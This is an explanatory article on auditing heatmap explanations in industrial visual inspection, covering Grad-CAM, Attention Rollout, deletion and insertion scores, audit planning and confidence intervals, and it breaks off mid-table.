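# Auditing heatmap explanations in industrial vision systems: scores, baselines, documentation and standards

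## Heatmaps in visual inspection and what an audit of them tests

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to find defects in manufactured goods, such as a missing component on a circuit board or a scratch on a casting. Typically, a camera photographs each part and a classifier, usually a deep neural network, accepts or rejects it. The network has millions of numerical parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why a particular part was rejected. Many systems therefore show the decision with a heatmap, an overlay that scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to the model's output. The method that produces the heatmap is called an explainer.

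*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people read such displays, includes a circuit-board inspection system among its examples. The system gives each board a quality score from 0 to 100 and rejects anything below 90. On the heatmap, yellow marks regions that strongly influenced the assessment and blue marks those that had little influence. According to the accompanying text, the map shows where an anomaly is but not its cause or type. In the experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers at a Siemens electronics factory saw a similar score, from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly faultless), and one of the two groups also saw a heatmap of where the defects were likely to be.

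An inspector may use the heatmap to decide where to look, while an engineer may use it to judge whether the classifier has learned to recognise defects. The engineer's use in particular assumes that the marked regions drove the classifier's output. An explanation audit is a planned, documented test of whether a system's heatmaps support the claims people make about them.

### How an explainer produces a heatmap

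Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, belongs to the family of explainers that *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) counts among the most commonly used in visual inspection. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image and produce a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids whose cells hold high values where some pattern (an edge, a texture, part of an object) is present. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, normally the last convolutional one, because its cells still correspond to positions in the image. It then gives each map a weight for the class in question:

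$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_k(i,j)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of feature map $k$, $s$ is the network's raw score for the class, before it converts scores into probabilities, and $F_k(i,j)$ is the value in cell $(i,j)$ of that map. The derivative is the rate at which the class score would rise if that value rose slightly. Averaging over all $Z$ cells gives one weight per map, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero:

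$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k F_k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for the class "scratch". A cell where the maps have values 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 and is highlighted. A cell with values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the ReLU step changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the heatmap to show only evidence for the class. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object and located it less accurately.

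The method's weights are a linear approximation of what the rest of the network does with the feature maps, so they may not capture how the network combines them. The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the heatmap look smooth, but a hairline crack may be much narrower than a single cell.

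Vision transformers call for a different explainer. A transformer of this kind cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token, the class token, from which it finally reads off its classification. In every layer an attention matrix $W$ sets how much each token draws on every other token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed Attention Rollout as a way to follow that mixing back to the input. Each layer also passes its input forward unchanged and adds the result of attention to it, so they average the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the unchanged part, and multiply the results from layer to layer:

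$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(l)} = A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

Multiplying the matrices sums each patch's contribution to the class token over all routes through the layers. For example, if the class token takes 0.6 of its content from token B in one layer, and B took 0.5 of its content from patch P in the layer below, that route adds 0.3 to P's share. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final matrix, rearranged into the grid of patches.

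Abnar and Zuidema built attention rollout for text and checked it by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recording the effect on the model's prediction. In a small six-layer model, the rank correlation between those effects and the attention scores at the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, trained to classify sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlation for rollout was only 0.13. They advise caution in interpreting the weights because the method makes many simplifying assumptions about how information moves through the network. Rollout is also limited for inspection because its formula doesn't refer to a class, so the map for "scratch" is the same as the map for "good part".

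Other common explainers include gradient methods and masking methods. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the class score is to each input pixel, without building the heatmap from feature maps. Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion sensitivity hides one patch at a time, while RISE applies thousands of random masks. Masking methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Native explainers suit the model's architecture and use its internal signals, as Grad-CAM does on a convolutional network and Attention Rollout does on a vision transformer.

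### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

An explainer will produce a heatmap for any image, and that heatmap can be good in one sense and useless in another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software whose terms are now used in other fields, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An auditor needs a narrower definition, so faithfulness here means how well the heatmap identifies the pixels that the model's output depends on, as measured under a stated protocol. Inspection adds a third property, localisation, which is how well the heatmap overlaps the real defect, whether or not the model used it.

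In a hypothetical case, a factory trains a classifier on photographs of steel brackets. Nearly all the scratched brackets in the training set happened to come from one station, where a dark clamp is visible in the corner of the picture. The classifier then rejects a new bracket with a confidence of 0.97. The photograph shows a scratch across the middle of the bracket and the clamp in the corner, and the heatmap highlights the scratch. When an engineer paints the scratch out of the image, the confidence stays at 0.97. When the engineer restores the scratch and paints out the clamp, it drops to 0.10. The classifier was relying on the clamp, even though the heatmap highlighted the scratch.

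The heatmap in this story is plausible, because any inspector would accept it, and it localises the scratch very well. It is also unfaithful, because the classifier's decision did not depend on the scratch. A heatmap that highlighted the clamp would have looked like a malfunction and scored zero for localisation, but the engineer could have learned from it that the classifier would pass scratched brackets from every other station. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. The same reasoning applies in a factory, where people are less likely to question a heatmap that highlights the defect than one that looks wrong.

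A deletion score is a systematic version of the test the engineer did by hand with two patches of paint. A program ranks the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, removes them in that order a few per cent at a time, and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the output depends on the top-ranked pixels, confidence drops early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. For the bracket, the program would remove the scratch pixels first, and confidence would stay near 0.97 until the removal reached the clamp.

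The score measures a heatmap's faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. For images, the most awkward assumption is about what to put in place of a removed pixel, since black, blur and a painted-in background all add new content that the model may react to.

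### How inspection papers present heatmaps

Most published inspection papers don't report tests of this kind. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, conclude from their reading of the literature that papers in the field overwhelmingly present heatmaps qualitatively, as pictures in which the method highlights "the right region". Jia and colleagues give no count, but individual papers fit the description.

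In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek compared explainers on photographs of metal castings and hot-rolled steel. They timed each method, judged heatmap quality from some visual examples, and recommended Grad-CAM over occlusion sensitivity for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM was faster and marked tighter areas. But of the two, only occlusion sensitivity measures how the model's confidence changes when part of the image is hidden, and a comparison by eye doesn't take that into account. The quantitative analysis they had in mind for later would have used outlines of the defects, which test localisation.

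Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied Grad-CAM, occlusion sensitivity and other explainers to casting and metal-surface defects. They describe their approach as structured interpretation of the outputs rather than developing quantitative metrics, and they treat operator studies as out of scope. They conclude that explanations make it possible to align model behaviour with physically interpretable defects. To the extent that this conclusion rests on bright regions falling on real defects, it is evidence of localisation, and the bracket classifier would have passed the same test.

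Some uses of a heatmap require only that it cover the defect. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* reports that researchers increasingly use class-activation heatmaps as rough labels for training a second model that outlines defects. For this purpose, it hardly matters why the first model reached its decision. The paper also describes earlier work that used Grad-CAM to help verify that a classifier's results were reasonable, which requires the heatmap to be faithful to the classifier.

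Counts of how many studies measure interpretability exist only for neighbouring fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Additive Manufacturing* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of industrial 3D printing and found that 21% assessed interpretability quantitatively. Most of those studies explained predictions from process data such as layer height, and only two used Grad-CAM, so the figure is at best a rough guide to camera inspection. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of 163 studies on the upkeep of railways, bridges and similar structures, reports that assessment often relies on subjective expert feedback and that few studies check whether explanations hold up when data are noisy or incomplete. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) is closer to factory inspection and covers 75 industrial and medical studies. It finds that no method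 is best everywhere, describes gradient-based heatmaps as fast but coarse, and outlines directions for standardised evaluation.

One exception is *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints* (2026), a paper on weld defects that tests its Grad-CAM heatmaps by altering the image and running the model again. It then analyses only the video frames whose heatmaps pass. That is a sensible way to find trustworthy examples, though an auditor would also want to know how many frames failed. All of this concerns published research, and manufacturers may run in-house tests that reviewers can't see.

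### Three additions to a heatmap, and two datasets

Jia and colleagues ask that a deployed system's heatmaps be accompanied by a quantitative faithfulness score, a model-agnostic baseline and an explicit report of the test protocol. They ask for a score, such as the deletion score, because a heatmap's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. The baseline is the result of an explainer that treats the same model as a black box. An auditor can learn little from a deletion score of 0.4 without knowing what a different ranking of the same pixels would score. The protocol matters because, in their experiments, the ranking of model and explainer pairs changed with the material used to replace removed pixels. They therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the model, explainer and replacement together, and decline to rank explainers in general.

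The proposal comes from a single preprint, posted in May 2026, with experiments on two public datasets. Its recommendations are modest enough to be justified largely by reasoning alone, but its numerical findings need replication on other products and cameras before anyone treats them as typical.

WM-811K, the main dataset, contains 811,457 wafer maps from semiconductor manufacturing, of which 172,950 were labelled by a person. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, or dies, and a wafer map is a small diagram of which dies passed their electrical test and which failed. Each pixel represents background, a pass or a fail. Eight of the nine classes are failure patterns, such as Center, Donut, Edge-Ring and Scratch, and the ninth, None, covers about 85% of the labelled maps. A classifier that always predicted None would be right about 85% of the time, so Jia and colleagues report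 accuracy averaged over the classes. They also kept all wafers from one production lot in the same partition, so that closely related wafers did not appear in both the training and test sets.

They resized the wafer maps to 64 × 64 pixels, which makes the heatmaps extremely coarse. In Swin-Tiny, one of their four networks, the last grid has 2 × 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM heatmap consists of four numbers stretched across the wafer.

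MVTec AD is closer to what most people would picture as inspection. It has 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, including carpet, leather, metal nuts and transistors, at 700 to 1,024 pixels a side. It also includes masks that mark the defects pixel by pixel. Jia and colleagues pooled the categories into a single task, classifying images as good (4,096) or defective (1,258), and started from networks already trained on everyday photographs. They trained each network only once on this dataset, compared with three times on the wafer maps, and call this part of the study exploratory.

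The masks allow localisation and faithfulness to be measured on the same images, and in this experiment the two measures ranked the heatmaps differently. Each of the four networks was paired with its native explainer. The vision transformer with Attention Rollout had the best overlap with the defects, at 0.244 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the other three pairs scored between 0.102 and 0.141. It also had the worst deletion score, 0.770 against 0.413 for the best pair. The transformer was also the least accurate classifier of the four, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, an engineer who chose among these heatmaps by their overlap with the defects would have picked the one that ranked lowest for faithfulness.

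## Writing the audit plan: the claim, the access, the images and the pass criteria

The vision transformer's heatmaps on the MVTec photographs could pass or fail an audit depending on whether the factory needs them to overlap with the defects or to be faithful to the model. An auditor who chooses between these requirements after seeing the scores can usually find one that makes the system look good. An audit plan guards against this by fixing the claim under test, the auditor's access to the model, the test images and the pass criteria before anyone computes a score.

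### From the intended use to a claim

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so an auditor can assess it only against a definite claim, which a heatmap doesn't supply. A bright region may mean that the model's decision depends on that region, or that the region alone would be enough to produce the decision. Suppose a classifier would reject a bracket for either of its two deep scratches, but the heatmap highlights only the left one. If the claim is that the left scratch is enough for a rejection, the heatmap is right, because the classifier still rejects an image in which only that scratch remains. The heatmap is wrong if the claim is that the rejection depends on the left scratch, because the right scratch keeps the confidence in rejection high after an engineer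 paints the left one out.

The deletion score tests whether the model's output depends on the top-ranked pixels. The insertion score tests whether those pixels are enough to produce the output, by restoring them to an empty image. Shanklin and colleagues prove that criteria of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they choose between the criteria based on how the explanation will be used.

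An engineer who uses heatmaps to approve a classifier assumes that they show what its decisions depend on. The audit therefore needs deletion scores on a broad sample of parts, followed by a check that the highlighted pixels belong to the defect. In *Explainability in Focus*, a seminar report on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) count fidelity, stability and coverage among the most important measures for auditing, and treat the joint performance of person and machine as irrelevant to it. Coverage, the range of cases that the explanations span, matters for approval because the engineer is generalising from individual heatmaps to the whole model.

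A heatmap that guides an inspector should instead be judged by how well the inspector and the system perform together. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and they separate what an ideal user could gain from what people actually gain. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, likewise calls for testing whether people perform better, instead of whether they find the explanation plausible. A trial in which inspectors work with and without the heatmap would provide this evidence. A faithful heatmap could fail such a trial, and the unfaithful one from the bracket example could pass because it points to the scratch.

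Some lines could use the heatmap to trigger automatic re-inspection, for instance by pointing a second, sharper camera at its brightest region. Jia and colleagues consider deletion and insertion scores the most relevant measures here. These scores seem insufficient on their own, because a perfectly faithful heatmap of the bracket classifier would point the second camera at the clamp. The plan should also require a localisation figure, such as the share of defects that fall inside the brightest region.

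A heatmap may also go into the part's file, so that someone can reconstruct the decision after a complaint. It then has to be reproducible as well as faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, distinguishes continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) from consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation). A stored heatmap needs consistency in particular. RISE, for example, uses random masks, so a second run gives a slightly different heatmap unless the factory has saved the random seed.

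Whatever the use, the claim should also name the system, the conditions and the criterion. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) describe robustness claims this way in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. In one of their examples, a classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the images carry noise of a stated severity. They warn that a result under one kind of change doesn't establish robustness under another. For the bracket line, the claim might be: "For version 4.2 of the classifier, on rejected brackets from stations 1 to 6, the Grad-CAM heatmap is better than a random pixel order at finding the pixels that the rejection depends on, by at least the margin stated below."

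### The eight-step workflow

Jia and colleagues arrange an audit in eight steps. In step 1, the auditor specifies the intended use, which may be model audit, defect localisation, human review or downstream automation. In steps 2 and 3, the auditor establishes how well the model classifies before scoring any heatmap. This order matters because even a faithful heatmap can explain decisions that nobody should use. In one of their own training runs, for example, a Swin-Tiny network failed to learn and reached an accuracy of only 23.4%, averaged over the classes.

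In step 4, the auditor selects the native explainer, which is Grad-CAM (4a) for networks that end in a grid of feature maps, such as Swin-Tiny, and Attention Rollout (4b) for those that predict from a class token. In steps 5 and 6, the auditor scores the heatmaps and runs the controls, which are a random ordering of the pixels, RISE and a second fill. If the claim fails, the auditor diagnoses the failure in step 7a and selects a deployment strategy with suitable caveats in step 8.

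The order is sensible, but a plan must also define "survive" in numbers and allow for an auditor who cannot carry out step 4 because the network belongs to someone else.

### What the auditor can reach

Owotogbe and colleagues describe three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor may have all of a network's weights and still not know which manufactured parts it was trained on.

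A factory that buys its inspection system often has a level of access between white-box and black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that deploys a third party's model and has its logs and configuration but not its weights. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on algorithm audits, uses the same word for access to some of the model's inner workings. Because the label is ambiguous, the plan should list the items the auditor will receive.

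An auditor can do much of the audit with queries alone, including scoring the supplier's heatmaps by deletion and insertion, running the random control and computing RISE or occlusion heatmaps for comparison. For this, the system must accept edited images, return a confidence and not just "accept" or "reject", and export the heatmap as numbers. Query time can also be a constraint. Deletion curves with 20 steps take about 4,000 queries for 200 images, while RISE with 4,000 masks per image takes 800,000. At ten queries a second, the curves take about seven minutes and the RISE heatmaps about 22 hours.

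With the full model, the auditor can recompute the supplier's heatmap, confirm which layer it came from, try another native explainer and look for the cause of a failure. An auditor who can only query the model can't explain a bad score. *Access Denied* attributes many disputes over audit methods to low-access audits, so it is worth negotiating for the weights, or for a supervised session on the supplier's machines, before signing the purchase contract.

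### Choosing the test images

If an auditor drew 200 labelled wafer maps at random, about 170 would belong to the class None and the eight failure patterns would share the other 30. Jia and colleagues instead drew 22 from each of the nine classes, or 198 for each trained network. This gives every defect type a usable sample, but the average score no longer reflects the mix of classes on the production line. For ResNet18+CBAM, a convolutional network with added attention modules, the average deletion score was 0.495 with equal classes, but it would be about 0.68 if None had its real share of 85% and the failure patterns split the rest equally. With the same weighting, the average for ViT-Tiny, the vision transformer with Attention Rollout, would rise from 0.211 to about 0.53.

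The None maps cause this shift, with average scores between 0.593 and 0.873 for the four networks. This is probably because a defect-free wafer still looks defect-free after a program blanks out part of it, so the confidence hardly falls whatever the ranking. An auditor should include good parts if the system shows heatmaps for them, and report them separately. Jia and colleagues scored only defective parts on MVTec AD, so that experiment provides no evidence about heatmaps shown for good ones.

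The sample also needs images that the network got wrong, because those are the decisions people investigate. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) audited heatmaps from three medical networks and reviewed the errors separately. When a network named the wrong disease, its heatmap still tended to concentrate on real abnormalities more than a calculated chance level would predict. For one network, 51.4% of the missed findings were "attentive" rather than "blind" misses. An inspector seeing such a heatmap might reasonably take it as support for the wrong answer. Errors are rare on a good line, so the auditor may have to collect false rejects and escaped defects over several weeks and keep them as a separate group. Jia and colleagues repeated their scoring on the 140 wafer maps that all four networks had classified correctly. The networks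 ranked in the same order, so errors had not produced the ranking.

Parts from one production lot often share a material batch, a tool setting and sometimes a systematic defect. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the network is tested on near-copies of its training images, and its accuracy and confidence curves may look better than they would on next month's parts. To avoid this, the auditor assigns each whole lot to a single set before gathering the images. Jia and colleagues split the wafer maps by lot, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Photographs of the same part also need to stay in one set. If a supplier trained the model, the auditor needs the supplier's list of training lots or must use lots made after training ended.

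The number of lots also affects how much evidence a sample contains. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents in video, calculates its uncertainty by resampling its 71 test videos instead of their frames, because models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos. By the same reasoning, 200 brackets from five lots may be closer to five observations than to 200. A sample of 200 brackets from 100 lots is much stronger and takes the same amount of computing.

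### Setting the pass criteria

An auditor should write down the pass criteria before scoring, as regulators in some industries expect of validation in general. A fixed threshold, such as a deletion score below 0.3, means different things on different systems. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM on photographs of hands, with blur as the fill. In Jia and colleagues' study of wafer maps, also with a blur fill, the three Grad-CAM heatmaps scored between 0.559 and 0.700. The score depends not only on the explainer but also on how large the object is, how many classes there are and how quickly the network loses confidence when any pixels disappear. It also depends on the fill. Changing only the fill from zeros to blur raised the score for ViT-Tiny's heatmaps from 0.221 to 0.693.

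A relative criterion removes much of this. The auditor deletes pixels from each image once in the heatmap's order and once in random order, and subtracts one score from the other. A network that loses confidence easily will do so in both runs, so most of that effect cancels. The criterion for the bracket claim could then be:

- On at least 200 rejected brackets from at least 50 lots, the heatmap's mean deletion score is lower than the random control's by 0.10 or more, with both a zero fill and a blur fill.
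- The 95% interval for that difference, calculated over lots, excludes zero with both fills.
- No defect type has a heatmap score worse than the random control's.

The 0.10 is only an illustration, but it would have separated the wafer-map results quite well. With a zero fill, ViT-Tiny's heatmaps beat random order by 0.26 and ResNet18+CBAM's by 0.01. Requiring two fills makes a heatmap less likely to pass because it happens to match one fill. It may also reject a heatmap because one fill is unsuitable, so the auditor should justify both fills in advance.

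Measures may still conflict, as overlap and deletion did on MVTec AD. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for describing such measures and recommends that authors state which property takes priority for the intended deployment and why. In an audit, this statement belongs in the plan. If it appears only in the results, readers can't tell whether the priority was based on the intended use or on the scores.

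### How certain the score is

A seed fixes a network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. One design trained from three seeds therefore gives three different networks, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that their heatmaps can differ too. Jia and colleagues' three seeds gave 3 × 198 = 594 deletion scores per design. For ResNet18+CBAM, the standard deviation across these scores was 0.270. If all 594 were independent, the 95% interval would be:

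$$0.495 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.270}{\sqrt{594}} = 0.495 \pm 0.022$$

But the images are nested within networks. Each group of 198 scores comes from a single network and shares its peculiarities. If the network is the unit instead, there are just three values, 0.486, 0.512 and 0.485, with a standard deviation of 0.0153:

$$0.494 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.0153}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.494 \pm 0.038$$

The multiplier 4.30 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating a spread from only three values. It accounts for all of the extra width, since the standard error is slightly smaller than before (0.009 against 0.011). The three networks had similar scores, but three are too few to show how much a fourth network's score might differ.

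| Network and explainer | Mean deletion score for each seed | 95% interval, images pooled | 95% interval, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221, 0.223, 0.188 | 0.192–0.231 | 0.162–0.259 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440, 0.413, 0.444 | 0.413–0.450 | 0.390–0.474 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486, 0.512, 0.485 | 0.474–0.515 | 0.456–0.532 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544, 0.514, 0.519 | 0.502–0.548 | 0.486–0.566 |

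ViT-Tiny is clearly ahead in both columns. The order of the two convolutional networks, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, is much less certain. DenseNet121 scored worse with all three seeds, but the gap was only 0.002 with one of them. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that even four runs that all agree cannot reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided sign test, which would take six.

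The training seed can matter far more than it did here. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, compared two versions of Grad-CAM on 2,996 images, using five networks that estimate where a person is looking, each trained from a different seed. They measured how far the estimate moved after they deleted the top-ranked pixels. With 10% of the pixels deleted, one version was ahead by 1.97 degrees, with an interval of ±0.10 when they resampled images and about ±0.58 when they compared the five networks. With 80% deleted, the other version was firmly ahead based on the interval from resampling images, but the test over networks showed no clear difference (p = 0.32).

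Some studies combine both sources of uncertainty. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, adds the variance from resampling its test participants to the variance between seeds:

$$SE^2 = V_{\text{boot}} + \frac{s^2}{3}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across three seeds, and the t multiplier is again 4.30. Using $0.270^2/594$ as a rough approximation of the first term gives ResNet18+CBAM an interval of about ±0.06. This is probably too wide, since some of the spread between seeds may come from the choice of images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) resamples the seeds first and then the images within each seed, which preserves the nesting but still draws from only three networks.

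These intervals describe the average score, not the score of a single heatmap. Scores for individual wafer maps have a standard deviation of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an inspector looking at one ResNet18+CBAM heatmap could easily have a case that scores 0.25 or 0.75. Roughly half of this variance comes from differences between classes, whose averages run from 0.195 for Near-full, where failures cover almost the whole wafer, to 0.762 for Edge-Ring. Per-class results are therefore more informative than the overall figure, although scores within a class still have a standard deviation of about 0.19 on average. With 22 images, a class average from one network is uncertain by about ±0.08. Narrowing that to ±0.05 would take about 56 independent images per class.

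A factory usually audits one network whose weights stay fixed while it is in service. The interval should therefore show how the score would change with different parts, not different training seeds, so it should be calculated over images or, preferably, over lots. For 198 independent images, it would be about ±0.04. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) gives intervals of this kind for single trained models and warns that a retrained model could score outside them. A pass therefore applies only to the version the auditor tested.

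An engineer choosing between designs that the factory will train and retrain needs to compare more trained networks, and more images cannot substitute for them. The comparison also needs a count of any training runs that failed, such as the Swin-Tiny run that Jia and colleagues replaced. If the spread between networks stayed the same, using six seeds instead of three would narrow the ResNet18+CBAM interval from ±0.038 to about ±0.016.

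## Scoring a heatmap by removing and restoring pixels

The pass criteria for the bracket claim use deletion scores, and two auditors can get different scores for the same heatmaps if they make different choices in calculating them. The basic method has changed little in ten years. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues, who flipped the pixels of binary images in order of relevance and measured the change in the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour images in 2017. A colour pixel has no opposite value, so they had to choose a replacement. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the deletion and insertion scores in the 2018 paper that introduced RISE.

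### Deletion and insertion step by step

To compute the deletion score of one heatmap, a program does the following:

1. It runs the network on the original image and records the predicted class and the confidence in that class.
2. It ranks all pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
3. It replaces the top 5% of pixels with the fill, runs the network again and records the confidence in the same class.
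4. It repeats this with the top 10%, 15% and so on, until the fill covers the whole image.
5. It plots the confidence against the fraction removed and calculates the area under the curve.

The insertion score uses the same ranking but starts from an empty image:

1. The program runs the network on an image that consists entirely of fill and records the confidence in the class.
2. It restores the top 5% of the original pixels, then the top 10% and so on, and records the confidence each time.
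3. It calculates the area under this second curve.

As integrals, the two scores are:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-f})\,df, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{+f})\,df$$

Here $p_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$, $x_{-f}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $f$ of pixels, and $x_{+f}$ is an image that contains only those pixels.

Suppose a classifier rejects a bracket with a confidence of 0.96, and the program measures each curve at only five points:

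| Pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence while removing | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Confidence while restoring | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines, so the two end points count half:

$$\text{Deletion} = 0.25 \times \Big(\frac{0.96}{2} + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \frac{0.05}{2}\Big) \approx 0.30$$

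$$\text{Insertion} = 0.25 \times \Big(\frac{0.05}{2} + 0.55 + 0.80 + 0.92 + \frac{0.96}{2}\Big) \approx 0.69$$

The scores add up to nearly 1 only by coincidence. The network receives three quarters of the pixels after the program removes the top quarter, but only the top quarter after the program restores it, and its confidence in one image doesn't determine its confidence in the other. Whether 0.30 is a good score also depends on what a random ordering of the same bracket's pixels would score.

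Five points are too few for a real audit. If the confidence never rises as pixels disappear, the true area in this example could be as low as 0.19, if each drop comes just after a measurement, or as high as 0.42, if each comes just before the next. With the 20 steps that Jia and colleagues used, the error is at most about 0.02 under the same assumption. Each step replaces about 205 pixels on their 64 × 64 wafer maps.

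Older papers often report the area over the curve instead. Tomsett and colleagues define it as an average drop from the initial confidence $p_0$ over $L$ steps, so a higher value is better:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(p_0 - p_k)$$

For the bracket, this gives (0.56 + 0.76 + 0.86 + 0.91) / 5 ≈ 0.62. Both versions depend on the initial confidence, where the curve starts. A decision that starts at 0.55 will tend to have a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.96, even if both heatmaps are useless, so an auditor should also report the initial confidence.

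### Choices that change the score

Jia and colleagues track the network's confidence in its predicted class, which suits an audit of the network's own decisions. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, track confidence in the correct class instead, because they compare two networks that do not always predict the same class. The two methods differ only when the network is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a scratch for a dent, tracking "dent" tests whether the heatmap explains the mistake, while tracking "scratch" tests whether it marks the evidence that should have led to the right answer.

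Confidence usually means a probability, but it can also mean the raw class score, or logit, that Grad-CAM uses. In a network with two classes, a lead of 10 in the raw score corresponds to a probability of 0.99995. If the program removes enough pixels to halve the lead, the probability is still 0.993, so the deletion curve looks flat. Probabilities this close to 1 are common. The network Tomsett and colleagues tested gave 59% of its images a confidence above 0.99. Raw scores avoid the flat stretch, but they have no fixed scale, so an auditor can't compare the areas under their curves between networks. Purchased systems may also export only probabilities.

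The program can remove single pixels or whole patches. Removing single pixels scattered over a scratch may leave the scratch visible under speckle, while removing a patch erases the scratch along with some of the surrounding metal. Tomsett and colleagues preferred single pixels because choosing a patch size means assuming how large the relevant features are. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared single pixels with 9 × 9 blocks, using the dataset's mean colour as the fill. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.89 for deletion and 0.87 for insertion. Either version is suitable for most purposes, provided the audit uses the same one throughout.

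Tied pixel values are easy to overlook. Grad-CAM's ReLU step can leave much of the heatmap at exactly zero. ViT-Tiny divides a wafer map into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so 16 pixels may share one value. Many sorting routines leave tied pixels in storage order, usually row by row from the top. If 60% of a heatmap is zero, the last 60% of its deletion curve then shows the effect of removing the remaining pixels from top to bottom. It is better to break ties at random, with a saved seed, and average over a few repeats.

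In a completely blank heatmap, all pixels are tied. Jia and colleagues found blank Grad-CAM maps mainly on wafers of the class None, where the network's last feature maps contained almost no positive evidence for the predicted class. Breaking ties at random gives a blank map the same score, on average, as a random ordering, which seems fair. Dropping blank maps from the sample would make the explainer look better than it is, so the audit should keep them and report their number.

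### Shorter summaries of the same curves

The area under a curve includes pixels that nobody would call important. The top-k confidence drop uses only the beginning: it is the fall in confidence after the program removes the top 5%, 10% or 20% of pixels. Jia and colleagues measured it on the wafer maps with a zero fill:

| Network and explainer | Drop, top 5% | Drop, top 10% | Drop, top 20% | Mean deletion score |
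|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.211 |
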